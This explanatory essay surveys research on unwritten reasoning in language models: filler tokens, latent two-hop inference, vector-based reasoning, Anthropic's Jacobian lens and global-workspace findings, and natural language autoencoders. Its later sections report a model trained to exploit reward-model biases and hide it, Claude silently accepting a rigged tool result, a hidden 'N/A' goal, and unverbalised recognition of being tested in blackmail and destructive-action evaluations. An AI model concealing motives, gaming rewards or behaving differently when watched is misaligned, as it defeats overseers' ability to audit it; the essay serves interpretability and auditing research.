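Another test gave Claude Opus 4.5 a second goal, which was to reply "N/A" instead of giving the product whenever the product was odd. Filler raised the rate at which it did so from 33.5% to 44.5%, with no loss of accuracy on the multiplications it answered. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that unwritten computation can serve a goal that doesn't appear in the text. But the computation may have been very simple. A product is odd only when both numbers are odd, so the model only needed to check their last digits. Filler made no significant difference on two rules that involved harder remainders.

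### The case for the broad answer

Wang offers the strongest support for the broad answer, although Wang's conclusion is about what researchers should study by default. To separate the effects of the written text, the hidden states and extra computation, researchers have to change one and keep the others as constant as possible.

Wang did this with several kinds of problem. In a corrected version of the maths word problem set GSM8K, Wang identified hidden states that seemed to carry intermediate results. Disabling them reduced accuracy by 8.6 percentage points more than a comparable sham intervention did, and restoring them recovered 6.3 points more than the sham did. Models also scored 4.9 points higher when Wang kept these states and corrupted the written text than when Wang kept the text and disabled the states.

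Wang treats the hidden states as the best default explanation but allows for exceptions. The text mattered more when a question-answering task required an explicit written plan for finding information. On hard maths problems that reward trying many approaches, extra computation of any kind helped most.

Suppose a model writes, "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin." Most people would call that reasoning. Claude's internal features for Texas play the same part without the writing. The mention of Dallas activates them, they lead to the answer, and replacing them with features for California changes the answer to Sacramento. If the written step is reasoning because of the part it plays in reaching the conclusion, the unwritten step should count too. The amount of computation can't explain the changed answer, because replacing Texas with California leaves that amount the same.

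Defenders of the narrow answer can resist this argument by holding that reasoning has to be deliberate, but they can no longer claim that nothing resembling an inference happens outside the text.

### Answers that skip the intermediate step

The argument fails if the model never takes the intermediate step. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, discusses the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could correctly answer "the United States" without working out the year, either because the country and the actor often appear in the same texts or because it is a common answer to such questions. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose starting name and answer might have appeared together in the training text.

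*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a stricter test, in which researchers trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. Because the facts were new, the models could not have already memorised answers that depended on them. The models could combine an invented fact with a real one, which is good evidence that they took an unwritten step. But they failed to combine two invented facts they had learned. Their ability was therefore real but unreliable, and tests that use only familiar facts can make it look more general than it is.

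The same worry applies to Dallas, since many texts mention Dallas and Austin together. The swap to California shows that the Texas step affected the answer, but the shortcut may have contributed too. So there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether the model inferred "Austin", and one could at most measure how much inference and memory each contributed.

### Models that think in vectors

Some experimental models can carry out a long series of steps without writing them down. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) explains Coconut, the design that introduced this approach. Coconut feeds the model's final activation vector back in as the input at the next position, whereas an ordinary model turns that vector into a token and loses whatever else it represented. A series of these vectors replaces the written chain of thought, and the model produces words only when it answers. In principle,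 one vector could represent several possible next steps at once.

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) describes a method for finding arithmetic in the vectors of Coconut and a related design called CODI. The method translates each vector into the numbers it most strongly suggests, then looks for calculations that lead from the numbers in the question, through successive vectors, to the final answer. To check these calculations, it substitutes a different number and tests whether the result changes as the arithmetic predicts.

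In one small CODI model, intermediate results appear in the vectors. Suppose a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits another 2, for a total of 24. The third of the model's six vectors represents 8, the team's size after the first round, and the fifth represents 16, the number who join in the second. Across many such problems, accuracy fell when researchers replaced these vectors with ones from problems with different intermediate results, but not when the replacements came from problems with the same intermediate results. The vectors evidently store the numbers, and the model uses them.

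Kshirsagar found something quite different in a chess model that used vectors in place of written analysis. Reinforcement learning raised the model's share of legal moves from 48% to 61%. Kshirsagar then replaced the vectors with a single fixed vector that contained no information about the board, and in another test disturbed them with random noise. Neither change measurably affected how often the moves were legal. Removing the vectors altogether hurt performance slightly, and performance collapsed only when they were set to exactly zero.

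Kshirsagar concludes that training with the vectors improved the model's weights, but that the model doesn't use the vectors' content when it plays. The model also didn't get better at finding the strongest move, so it may never have learned to analyse positions in several steps. Chess and school arithmetic are different tasks, so the two results don't conflict, but they do show that a model trained with extra vectors to reason in doesn't necessarily use them for reasoning.

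### Where the broad answer could draw the line

Under the broad answer, the same test can apply to all these cases. A computation counts as inference if it passes through an intermediate state that represents something relevant, and changing that state changes the answer to the one that follows from the new content. The Texas features and the numbers in the CODI vectors pass this test. The chess vectors fail because their content makes no difference to the answer. The filler cases remain undecided because nobody has identified an intermediate result that the models compute during the filler and then use.

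This test excludes pure lookup. If Claude had only memorised "Austin" as the end of the sentence, the researchers would have had no Texas step to replace. The test does allow inference built from lookups. Claude recalls that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, and it has memorised the sum of 6 and 9. It infers by using one recalled fact to find the next, or by combining a last digit with an estimate. People who know their multiplication tables do long multiplication in much the same way.

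Some things that few people would call reasoning also pass the test. A pocket calculator adding 36 and 59 stores a carried 1, and if an engineer changed it to 0, the calculator would show 85 instead of 95, as we would predict from the arithmetic. A language model choosing between "is" and "are" may first represent the subject as plural, and changing that representation could change the verb.

Someone who gives the broad answer could accept that these are very simple cases of reasoning, but the word would then cover so much of what a network does that it would be uninformative. Or they could count a result as part of reasoning only if it has more than a single fixed use. That would exclude a calculator's carried digit, which can affect only the next column, but include Claude's feature for 6 plus 9, which helps to complete both sums and citations. But the more uses they require, the closer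 they come to the middle answer, which counts only accessible content.

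## Which internal activity can a model report and put to flexible use?

Under the middle answer, unspoken content counts as reasoning only if a model can report it and use it for many different tasks. Applying this answer requires knowing which internal activity meets that condition. The main experiments on this so far use an idea from the study of consciousness.

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars set out in a 1988 book, holds that the brain contains many specialised processors, for tasks such as recognising faces or parsing sentences, which work mostly separately and unconsciously. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all the processors. The person can then talk about it, keep it in mind and combine it with other thoughts. The workspace can hold very little at a time, so most of what the brain processes never enters it.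 In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) describe a version of the theory in which brain cells with long-range connections do the broadcasting. Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop this version.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the July 2026 paper that includes the experiment with spiders and ants, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether language models have developed something similar. They looked for content that a model can report, call up on instruction, reason with and apply to many tasks, but that most of the model's other activity does not use.

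### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, translates a model's activations into words. It uses the effects of very small changes to an activation, which pass through the remaining layers and make some words slightly more likely and others slightly less likely.

A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number in one list changes in response to a small change in each number in another. For each layer *l*, Gurnee and colleagues calculate the Jacobians that relate activations at that layer to activations at the final layer, and average them:

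Jₗ = average of [ ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₗ(t) ]

Here hₗ(t) is the activation at layer *l* and position *t*, and h_final(t′) is the final layer's activation at the same position or a later one. The average covers such pairs of positions across 1,000 varied texts. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this average and then apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(hₗ) = softmax( W · norm( Jₗ hₗ ) )

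The function "norm" rescales the result. W, the unembedding, is the fixed matrix that normally turns the final layer's output into a score for every token. The function "softmax" then converts the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The tokens with the highest scores form the readout.

Averaging over many texts separates a representation's general effect on what the model says from its effect in one particular text. In the question about legs, a stronger representation of a spider makes "8" more likely, but only because the question is about legs. Over a thousand unrelated texts, effects like this should largely cancel out, leaving the representation's general tendency to make the model say "spider".

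The average also includes words that the model might say much later. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and contributed to the external commentary, gives the example of Michael Jordan. When a model reads the name, it recalls facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago", which may be relevant to later text but are unlikely to be the next word. An older method, the logit lens, omits the Jacobian and applies the model's last steps directly to an earlier activation, so it is better at showing what the model is about to say.

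*J-Space* (2026), an independent guide to the research, compares the logit lens with the Jacobian lens on Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small model with 34 layers. Given the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layers 22 to 24, after which words such as "legs" and "claws" ranked higher. The methods differ in degree, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens captures much of the same structure, though less reliably.

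### From readouts to the J-space

At each layer, every token in the vocabulary has a direction called its J-lens vector. The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so mixing enough of these vectors could reproduce practically any activation. If every such mixture counted as accessible, almost all of the model's internal activity would count.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as all sums of a few J-lens vectors in positive amounts, usually no more than 25 vectors. To estimate how many are active at once, they added vectors one at a time until the next one improved the match to the activation no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened at about 25 vectors. The J-space part of an activation is the closest match that such a sum can give, and the non-J-space part is the remainder.

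The same numbers carry both the J-space and the rest of the network's activity, so the J-space isn't a separate region, despite its name. Its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers and mostly show the next word in the last few. Gurnee and colleagues place the workspace between these two groups of layers, though they admit that they drew its upper boundary after looking at the results.

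In the workspace layers that *J-Space* measured, the J-space part accounts for at most about 10% of the variance in activations, a measure of how much they differ from one another. *J-Space* warns that this doesn't mean the J-space part contains 10% of the model's information. A small difference between two activations can affect the output much more than a large one.

### Replacing an unspoken step

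To turn "spider" into "ant", the researchers measure how strongly each activation points along the two words' J-lens vectors. They then swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. If the amounts were 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", they would become 1 and 5. The later layers then process the altered activation as usual, which is how the answer became "6".

Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, each time replacing that step with a random alternative of the same kind. The model's top answer changed to the one that fit the substitute in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

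The researchers also swapped the answers themselves, "8" for "6", at different depths. Swapping the animals typically took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model first represents the animal and only later works out the number. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the vector for "ant" might happen to contain a little of the vector for "6". In that case, swapping the animals would insert the new answer directly, and the model wouldn't have to infer anything.

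Some unspoken steps form longer sequences. When Opus 4.5 completed "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", 21 reached the top of the readout first, then 42, and finally 49. Others involve planning ahead. Sonnet 4.5 had to write a second line to rhyme with "The soldier marched into the night", and "fight" was in the readout before the model began the line "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead, so the planned rhyme had also affected the word before it.

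None of this shows that the J-space part of an activation matters more than the rest. To test that, the researchers represented each intermediate step without using the J-lens. To represent China, for example, they averaged the model's activations over prompts that implied China through different clues, then subtracted the average for all the intermediate steps. They split the result into a J-space part, which typically had only 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder, then swapped each part separately. They ran a similar test on reports, in which the model had to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. The table gives the share of swaps that worked in each test.

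| What the researchers swapped | Swapped-in item among the model's top five reports | Two-step answer changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row explains most of the remainder's effect. If researchers alter only the remainder, later layers can compute the new concept from it and write that concept into the J-space, which then changes the answer. When the researchers prevented this by holding the relevant J-space content at its original values, altering the remainder lost nearly all its effect.

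The J-lens selects directions that affect what a model outputs, so a sceptic could say it was bound to produce these results. That objection is fair for the reports but less convincing for the two-step questions. There, the lens picks out the direction that makes the model output "spider", a word the model never outputs when answering. Nothing in the method guarantees that the same direction will also lead the model to the number of legs.

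### One representation, several uses

Accessible content also has to be available for different tasks. Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts that asked for France's capital, its main language and its continent. In each, they made exactly the same swap, replacing the model's internal representation of France with that of China. The model answered with China's capital, language and continent, so all three tasks evidently use the same representation of the country.

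Across 16 such tasks, involving countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling its strength raised this to 101. The swap worked best for countries and badly for number words. Most failures came where the original concept was only weakly present in the readout. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a form that doesn't match the vectors for number words. So the evidence for flexible use is good for countries, but it doesn't show that every word in a readout is equally available for every purpose.

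### Computation that does not need the J-space

A model can do some tasks that depend on a piece of information without using the J-space version of that information. In one experiment, the researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. In another, they gave it a text with lines of roughly equal length. To continue the text in the same format, a model has to track line length to break lines in the right places. Here the researchers replaced any count in the forties with the corresponding count in the sixties.

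| Task | Is the information in the J-space? | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the Spanish passage | Yes | None: the model continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | None: the model still notices an inserted French sentence |
| Name the language | Yes | "Spanish" becomes "French" |
| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | Gabriel García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
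| Continue text with regular line breaks | No | None: the lines break in the same place |
| State the length of a line | Yes | "46" becomes "65" |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes | "F" becomes "S" |

The pattern held across eight passages in the language experiment and eleven in the line-length experiment. Every task requires information about the language or the line length, and the model usually performs the task correctly. It seems to use this information in two ways. It can write Spanish or break a line without using the representation it reports from, but it needs that representation to name the language or work out a letter from the count. It brings the count into the J-space when a question requires it.

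The researchers also removed J-space content more generally, by deleting the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position across a range of layers. They spared vectors for words the model was about to say, so that the deletion would not simply block its answer. The most extensive version reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero, but hardly affected performance on multiple-choice exam questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, or finding an answer in a passage. Sonnet 4.5 fell well below an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on analogies, summaries, translation and sonnets.

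Deleting Claude's J-space hurt its performance on maths word problems much less when it could write out its working, so the deletion mainly impaired reasoning that the model would otherwise have done silently. Anthropic's plain-language account was therefore too sweeping in describing Claude without its J-space as a model that "still interacted normally, but lost its higher-order cognitive functions".

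The line between automatic and flexible tasks may also be surprising. Performance fell on open-ended trivia questions, which seem to need only recall, but not on multiple-choice exams. Gurnee and colleagues suggest defining a computation as automatic if it doesn't depend on the J-space. Automatic tasks could then do without the J-space by definition, and experiments could show only which tasks are automatic. The tests with Spanish and line breaks are more informative, because the researchers chose them as clear examples of the distinction.

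### What the middle answer counts

On the middle answer, "spider" is part of the model's reasoning about legs. The model can report content of this kind and use it for other purposes, and replacing it changes the answer. The length of a line isn't part of the model's reasoning while the model uses it only to decide where to break the line. If a user then asks for the first letter of that number's name, the same information becomes part of the reasoning. On the middle answer, then, whether information counts as part of reasoning depends on how the model uses it on a given occasion.

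When the model continued the Spanish passages, "Spanish" was in its J-space, so the model could presumably have reported it, but replacing it didn't change the continuation. It would be odd to say that a model reasoned from something that didn't affect what it wrote. A defender of the middle answer should therefore refine it to require both that the content is accessible and that the model uses the accessible version to reach its answer.

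Under the middle answer, internal activity can count as reasoning even if nobody asked for it. Both "spider" and the "dangerous" that appeared when a user described a Tylenol overdose can count, if the model could report them and they affected its answer. The middle answer therefore includes more than the narrow one, which would also require the model to have produced them on purpose.

One argument for making access the test is that it separates thinking about something from merely responding to it. A thermostat responds to the temperature but can do only one thing with it. A model that has "France" in its J-space can use it to name the capital, the language or the continent, depending on the question. That is much closer to what people mean by having a thought and reasoning from it. The same test excludes the pocket calculator's carried digit, which was a problem for the broad answer.

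Access also matters when someone wants a model to explain itself. Asking why a model didn't cite something makes more sense if the content was accessible, because the model could then in principle have cited it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59 suggests that it had no access to its actual method. On the middle answer, that addition was automatic. But when Opus 4.5 goes from 21 to 42 to 49, the intermediate results are in the J-space, so they can be part of its reasoning even if the way it doubles 21 is not.

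Gurnee and colleagues warn that if training reinforces a harmful behaviour often enough, the model might come to produce it automatically, without using the J-space. According to the middle answer, the model could then stop reasoning its way to the behaviour while the behaviour stayed the same. This isn't absurd, because people have habits that began as deliberate choices. But someone checking a model for dangerous behaviour can't treat the absence of accessible reasoning as reassurance.

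### A set, a stream or a workspace?

Also in the external commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status, separate three claims that the phrase "global workspace" combines. The weakest is that some representations in a model are accessible. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that the stream is the kind of workspace global workspace theory describes, which connects specialised modules and broadcasts to all of them.

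Butlin and colleagues find the evidence for the weakest claim strong. They see promising signs of a stream but aren't convinced. One sign is limited capacity. Gurnee and colleagues had the model read lists of 80 words and checked how many it still represented at each comma. When the words were unrelated, the readout contained about six of the words the model had read, with only one or two at any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the model had read the first few, including animals it had not read yet. The model was evidently representing the category rather than remembering the items. Butlin and colleagues reply that the lens may miss concepts that have no one-word name, so counting active words may underestimate how much the model can hold.

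A second sign of shared machinery for access comes from attention heads, the components that move information between positions. Some of them copy J-space content especially strongly and accurately. When researchers switched off the top 1%, the model's rate of reporting a thought they had inserted fell from 54% to 9%, while its most likely next word changed at only 5% of positions. But the researchers chose the heads by their average performance, and Butlin and colleagues point out that each might handle only fragments of the J-space.

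They are more doubtful about the full global workspace. Language models may not have modules that do sophisticated work independently, and without such modules it is unclear what global broadcast would mean. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the global workspace as "debated" for a language model on its own, but places agentic systems closer to the theory because they can have a shared memory that supplies information to separate components for perception, planning and action.

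The middle answer doesn't need modules, so it could still be true if the strongest claim were false, but it would be harder to defend without a stream. Butlin and colleagues imagine a model in which some representations are accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, with little influence between the two. Each might pass a test of access, but the model couldn't readily combine them to reach a conclusion. "Accessible" would then cover several different abilities, and it would be harder to argue that access marks the boundary of reasoning. The arithmetic sequence and the two-step questions are evidence against such fragmentation, since one accessible result leads to the next, but each tests a narrow range of content.

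### What resembles the brain

Dehaene and Naccache call the J-space a landmark in consciousness research because something like a workspace emerged through training without anyone building it in. They see the same division in the model as in people, who can do routine processing unconsciously but need conscious access to combine information in new ways.

Dehaene and Naccache at first thought an important piece of evidence was missing. In the brain, information enters the workspace through "ignition", a sudden, all-or-none change that settles on one interpretation of what a person perceives. Gurnee and colleagues then tested for this by filling the gap in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with varying blends of the inputs for two countries. In early layers, the activation shifted gradually with the blend. From the start of the workspace layers, it stayed close to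 the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Dehaene and Naccache take this as a sign of all-or-none entry, though they still consider full ignition unproven.

They also proposed a test based on conditioning experiments, in which people and animals learn that one event predicts another. When there is a gap between the two events, learning the connection seems to require awareness. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, so that "river" always follows "violin", with a varying number of irrelevant words between them. In preliminary results, deleting J-space content impaired the model's prediction when there were words in between, but not when there were none. If this result holds up, it will add a new kind of evidence for the middle answer, because much of human reasoning involves keeping information available over a delay.

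Models also differ considerably from the brain. The brain's workspace keeps information active through loops between regions, whereas a standard transformer sends information through its layers only once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the sequence of layers might serve some of the same function as these loops, and that writing tokens and reading them back forms another kind of loop. A person's memory of what was in the workspace fades within seconds, but a model can use attention to retrieve activations from any earlier point in the text. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations.

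For the middle answer, a model's lack of loops matters more than its lack of a body, which doesn't matter much. Without loops, a model is limited in how long it can develop an accessible thought before it has to write something, whereas a person can think about an idea for minutes without speaking.

Someone can accept the middle answer, that a model reasons with whatever it can report and use flexibly, and still deny that the model has subjective experience. In Dehaene and Naccache's view, being conscious of something is simply having it in the workspace. Butlin and colleagues distinguish this kind of access from subjective experience, and they remain highly uncertain whether language models have any experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position.

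### Does the result hold outside Claude?

Gurnee and colleagues' findings in Claude partly persuaded Nanda, who thinks the evidence for a "cognitive space", where a model stores intermediate results during a forward pass, is overwhelming. Nanda declines to give a strong opinion on whether this space is analogous to a global workspace. The reason to expect such a space is efficiency, which has nothing to do with consciousness. If many parts of a network produce or use the concept of basketball, it is efficient for them all to represent it in the same way, just as different parts of a program can share code.

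With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, Nanda also tried to reproduce the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. The results were mixed:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Concepts shared between languages | Reproduced, both in readouts and in swaps |
| Recognising a misspelt word | Reproduced |
| Changing what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Bringing a concept to mind on instruction | Moderate success |
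| Two-step factual questions | Swaps had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Planned rhymes | Not reproduced |
| Multistep arithmetic | Not reproduced |

The result on two-step questions matters most for the middle answer. For example, a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could work out that the country is France and then recall its capital. Alternatively, "champagne" could activate a general idea of Frenchness while "capital" activates a general idea of capital cities, and adding the two could give Paris without France ever being a separate step. In that case, swapping France should work no better than swapping Paris, and on Qwen it worked worse.

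For Claude, swapping the intermediate step takes effect earlier than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation. For Qwen, Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, with too many pairs as closely related as France and Paris. The failures on rhymes and arithmetic might also be due to mistakes in the replication or a less capable model. These suggestions are reasonable but untested. The replication is therefore much stronger evidence that Qwen has shared, readable concepts than that it reasons with them one step at a time.

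*JLence* (2026) recreates the lens from its published description and runs on a Mac with Qwen and Gemma models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, which makes the lens easier for outsiders to test. Its checks confirm that the software calculates the Jacobian correctly, but they don't by themselves show that smaller models have a workspace.

Nanda's team also found that "what does it mean" and a few similar Chinese phrases, which are single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, appeared in the readout when Qwen processed ambiguous sentences, such as lines of poetry that looked at first like prose. The phrases appeared much less often when it processed encyclopaedia articles. Gurnee and colleagues had not reported this pattern in Claude. When Nanda's team steered Qwen away from these phrases, it was less likely to recognise puns and rhymes. For example, given the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is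 hard to beat", the unaltered model explained the joke, while the steered model praised the nutritional value of eggs.

The finding is preliminary. The team tested only a few prompts, chosen because the phrases were prominent in them, and deleting the phrases had little effect, although steering against them had more. But the finding hints that accessible content may include more than the intermediate results of a calculation. If these phrases do what Nanda thinks they do, the model registered that a sentence needed interpreting, and this helped it interpret the sentence, although nobody had asked what it meant.

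## How far can readings of a model's unspoken thoughts be trusted?

Much of the evidence about unwritten reasoning comes from tools that turn activations into something people can read. These tools make mistakes, and even a correct reading can mislead, because an activation may contain information that the model doesn't use.

While checking Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a code tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. A user asked Claude to use the tool for the sum, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. An attribution graph indicated that Claude had already worked out the answer while reading the question. Features for numbers ending in 92 were active at the tool's output, but features for numbers ending in 91 had more influence on the reply.

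A probe trained to detect "492" in Claude's activations would probably have found it, but this would have shown only that the activations contained the tool's result, not that Claude was relying on it. To test whether Claude used the result, a researcher would have to intervene, for instance by replacing the features for 92 with features for 57. If Claude still answered 491, the tool's result evidently wasn't determining the answer. By contrast, when Lindsey and colleagues replaced a model's representation of Texas with one of California, the answer changed to Sacramento, so the model was using its representation of the state.

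### What the tools produce and what they miss

A linear probe outputs a score for one question, such as whether a prompt is a test. It can't reveal anything that researchers didn't think to look for. Because they train it on labelled examples, it may also detect something that merely accompanies the label, such as the usual layout of tests.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a small number of features, much like those in attribution graphs. It doesn't need a question in advance. It outputs a list of active features, which need labelling just as those in attribution graphs do. According to *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), these labels vary substantially in reliability. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that even a label that fits new passages may be wrong, because it may describe something that usually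 occurs alongside what the feature represents. The network may also have no feature for the concept that matters.

A J-lens readout lists words without showing how they relate. A good readout for "Alice lent Bob a book" might include "Alice", "Bob" and "lend", but so might one for "Bob lent Alice a book". Some concepts also have no single-token name, although *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to read concepts that take several tokens. Readouts from the early layers are mostly noise, so we can infer little from a word's absence there.

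Nanda thinks the J-lens is clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less useful for confirming them. In one of Anthropic's examples, the readout indicated that a model had registered some search results as a prompt injection, which is an attempt to control a model through instructions planted in what it reads. Nanda would not have thought of that explanation on first reading the transcript. But Nanda wants more data on how often the lens produces false positives. If the lens suggested that a model had recognized a test without saying so, Nanda would treat that as only moderate evidence.

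### How a natural language autoencoder works

An activation verbalizer writes sentences, so it can express who lent the book to whom, but a fluent sentence can be false. Anthropic introduced its natural language autoencoder (NLA) in May 2026. The NLA is meant to tie the sentences to the activation by checking whether they contain enough information to rebuild it.

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token, and writes a few short passages about the activation. The reconstructor receives only those passages and produces a list of numbers. Training rewards the verbalizer when these numbers are close to the original activation, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring them closer. It also penalises the verbalizer for straying too far from its initial way of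 writing, which helps keep the text readable.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (mean squared distance of the activations from their average)

A score of 1 means the NLA rebuilds the activation perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average activation. The NLAs for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8. The score does not directly measure whether the sentences are true.

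Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested some readings by intervention. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the NLA's text mentioned a rabbit at the end of that line. The researchers changed the text to refer to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between them to Claude's own activation. Claude then often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", though the intervention worked only about half the time. A sceptic could say that the intervention made Claude more likely to write "mouse" whether or not Claude had planned a rhyme.

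Another experiment partly answers that objection. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steered Claude with the difference between the two versions. This made Claude give odd numbers more often than a random change did. The edit didn't include a number Claude could repeat, so the altered state seems to have influenced the choice. However, Claude's original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the experiment through Claude's public interface.

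A reading can also be useful before anyone has confirmed it. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one such conversation, the NLA's text referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

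### Unspoken recognition of tests

Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for signs that Claude recognises that it is being tested but doesn't say so. The researchers took 50 random tokens from Claude's responses in each transcript and generated a description of the activation at each one. If any description referred to a test, they counted the transcript as one in which Claude recognised the test.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports how often readings of Claude's unspoken thoughts suggested that it believed it was being tested. The rate was 16% on a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, although Claude never mentioned being tested. It was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding problems, and below 1% in real conversations on Claude.ai.

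The difference between tests and real use suggests that the NLA detects something real. When researchers steered Claude towards or away from recognising a test, the rate of detected recognition rose or fell accordingly. Rewriting test prompts to resemble ordinary requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged. But the percentages don't measure how strongly Claude suspects a test, and they depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the NLA detected recognition less often than Claude openly mentioned it.

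It is less clear what the NLA detects. On SWE-bench, some descriptions mentioned the benchmark's format by name. Šekrst and Geld argue that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to all these changes just as a belief about being tested would. A student can notice that a page looks like an exam paper without believing they are sitting an exam. These checks also don't show that the state changed what Claude did, let alone what it would reveal about Claude's values.

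### Finding a motive that researchers planted

Researchers can check a reading more directly against something they trained into the model themselves. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide this. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes because the documents claimed that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

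An automated auditor had to discover the motive behind these habits. Without access to the training data, it succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. A sparse autoencoder could reveal a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the general idea of exploiting biases in reward models.

This is good evidence that an NLA can reveal something true that a model conceals. But the auditor failed at least 85% of the time, and it didn't find significantly more odd habits with the NLA than without it. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the general idea. An auditor that looked only at that layer could wrongly conclude that the model had no such motive.

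### False statements

Anthropic acknowledges that NLA descriptions can be wrong. A description from the couplet experiment included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) found that 64% of the claims Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA made about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of its claims about a person or other entity and 24% of its claims about a specific detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several nearby positions.

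Anthropic's publicly released NLAs for open models are no more reliable. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the NLAs' claims against the source text. For all four NLAs, more than 75% of claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. However, a separate model that read only the NLAs' descriptions could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96.6% of the time.

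Descriptions can contain a good deal of correct information even when their sentences are mostly false. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the NLA's description included "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The surname is wrong each time but close enough to help identify the activation. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, unsupported claims became more common as the NLAs got better at rebuilding activations.

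These error rates cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check. The most important claims here are about what the model suspects, plans or believes, and nobody knows how often those are wrong.

### Where the language of thought comes from

A new copy of a model produces nonsense when asked to describe activations, so Anthropic first trained the verbalizer on descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers gave Opus passages of text and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where each passage stopped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that this prompt "leads the witness".

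Some of the resulting style, such as short paragraphs with topic headings, persisted throughout later training, and the habit of describing activations as thoughts may have too. When a description of Claude's activations in the blackmail test reads "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", the suspicion may come from the activation and the inner-monologue phrasing from the verbalizer's training. The researchers mostly used ordinary documents rather than conversations at this stage, which may reduce the problem, but they didn't study it carefully.

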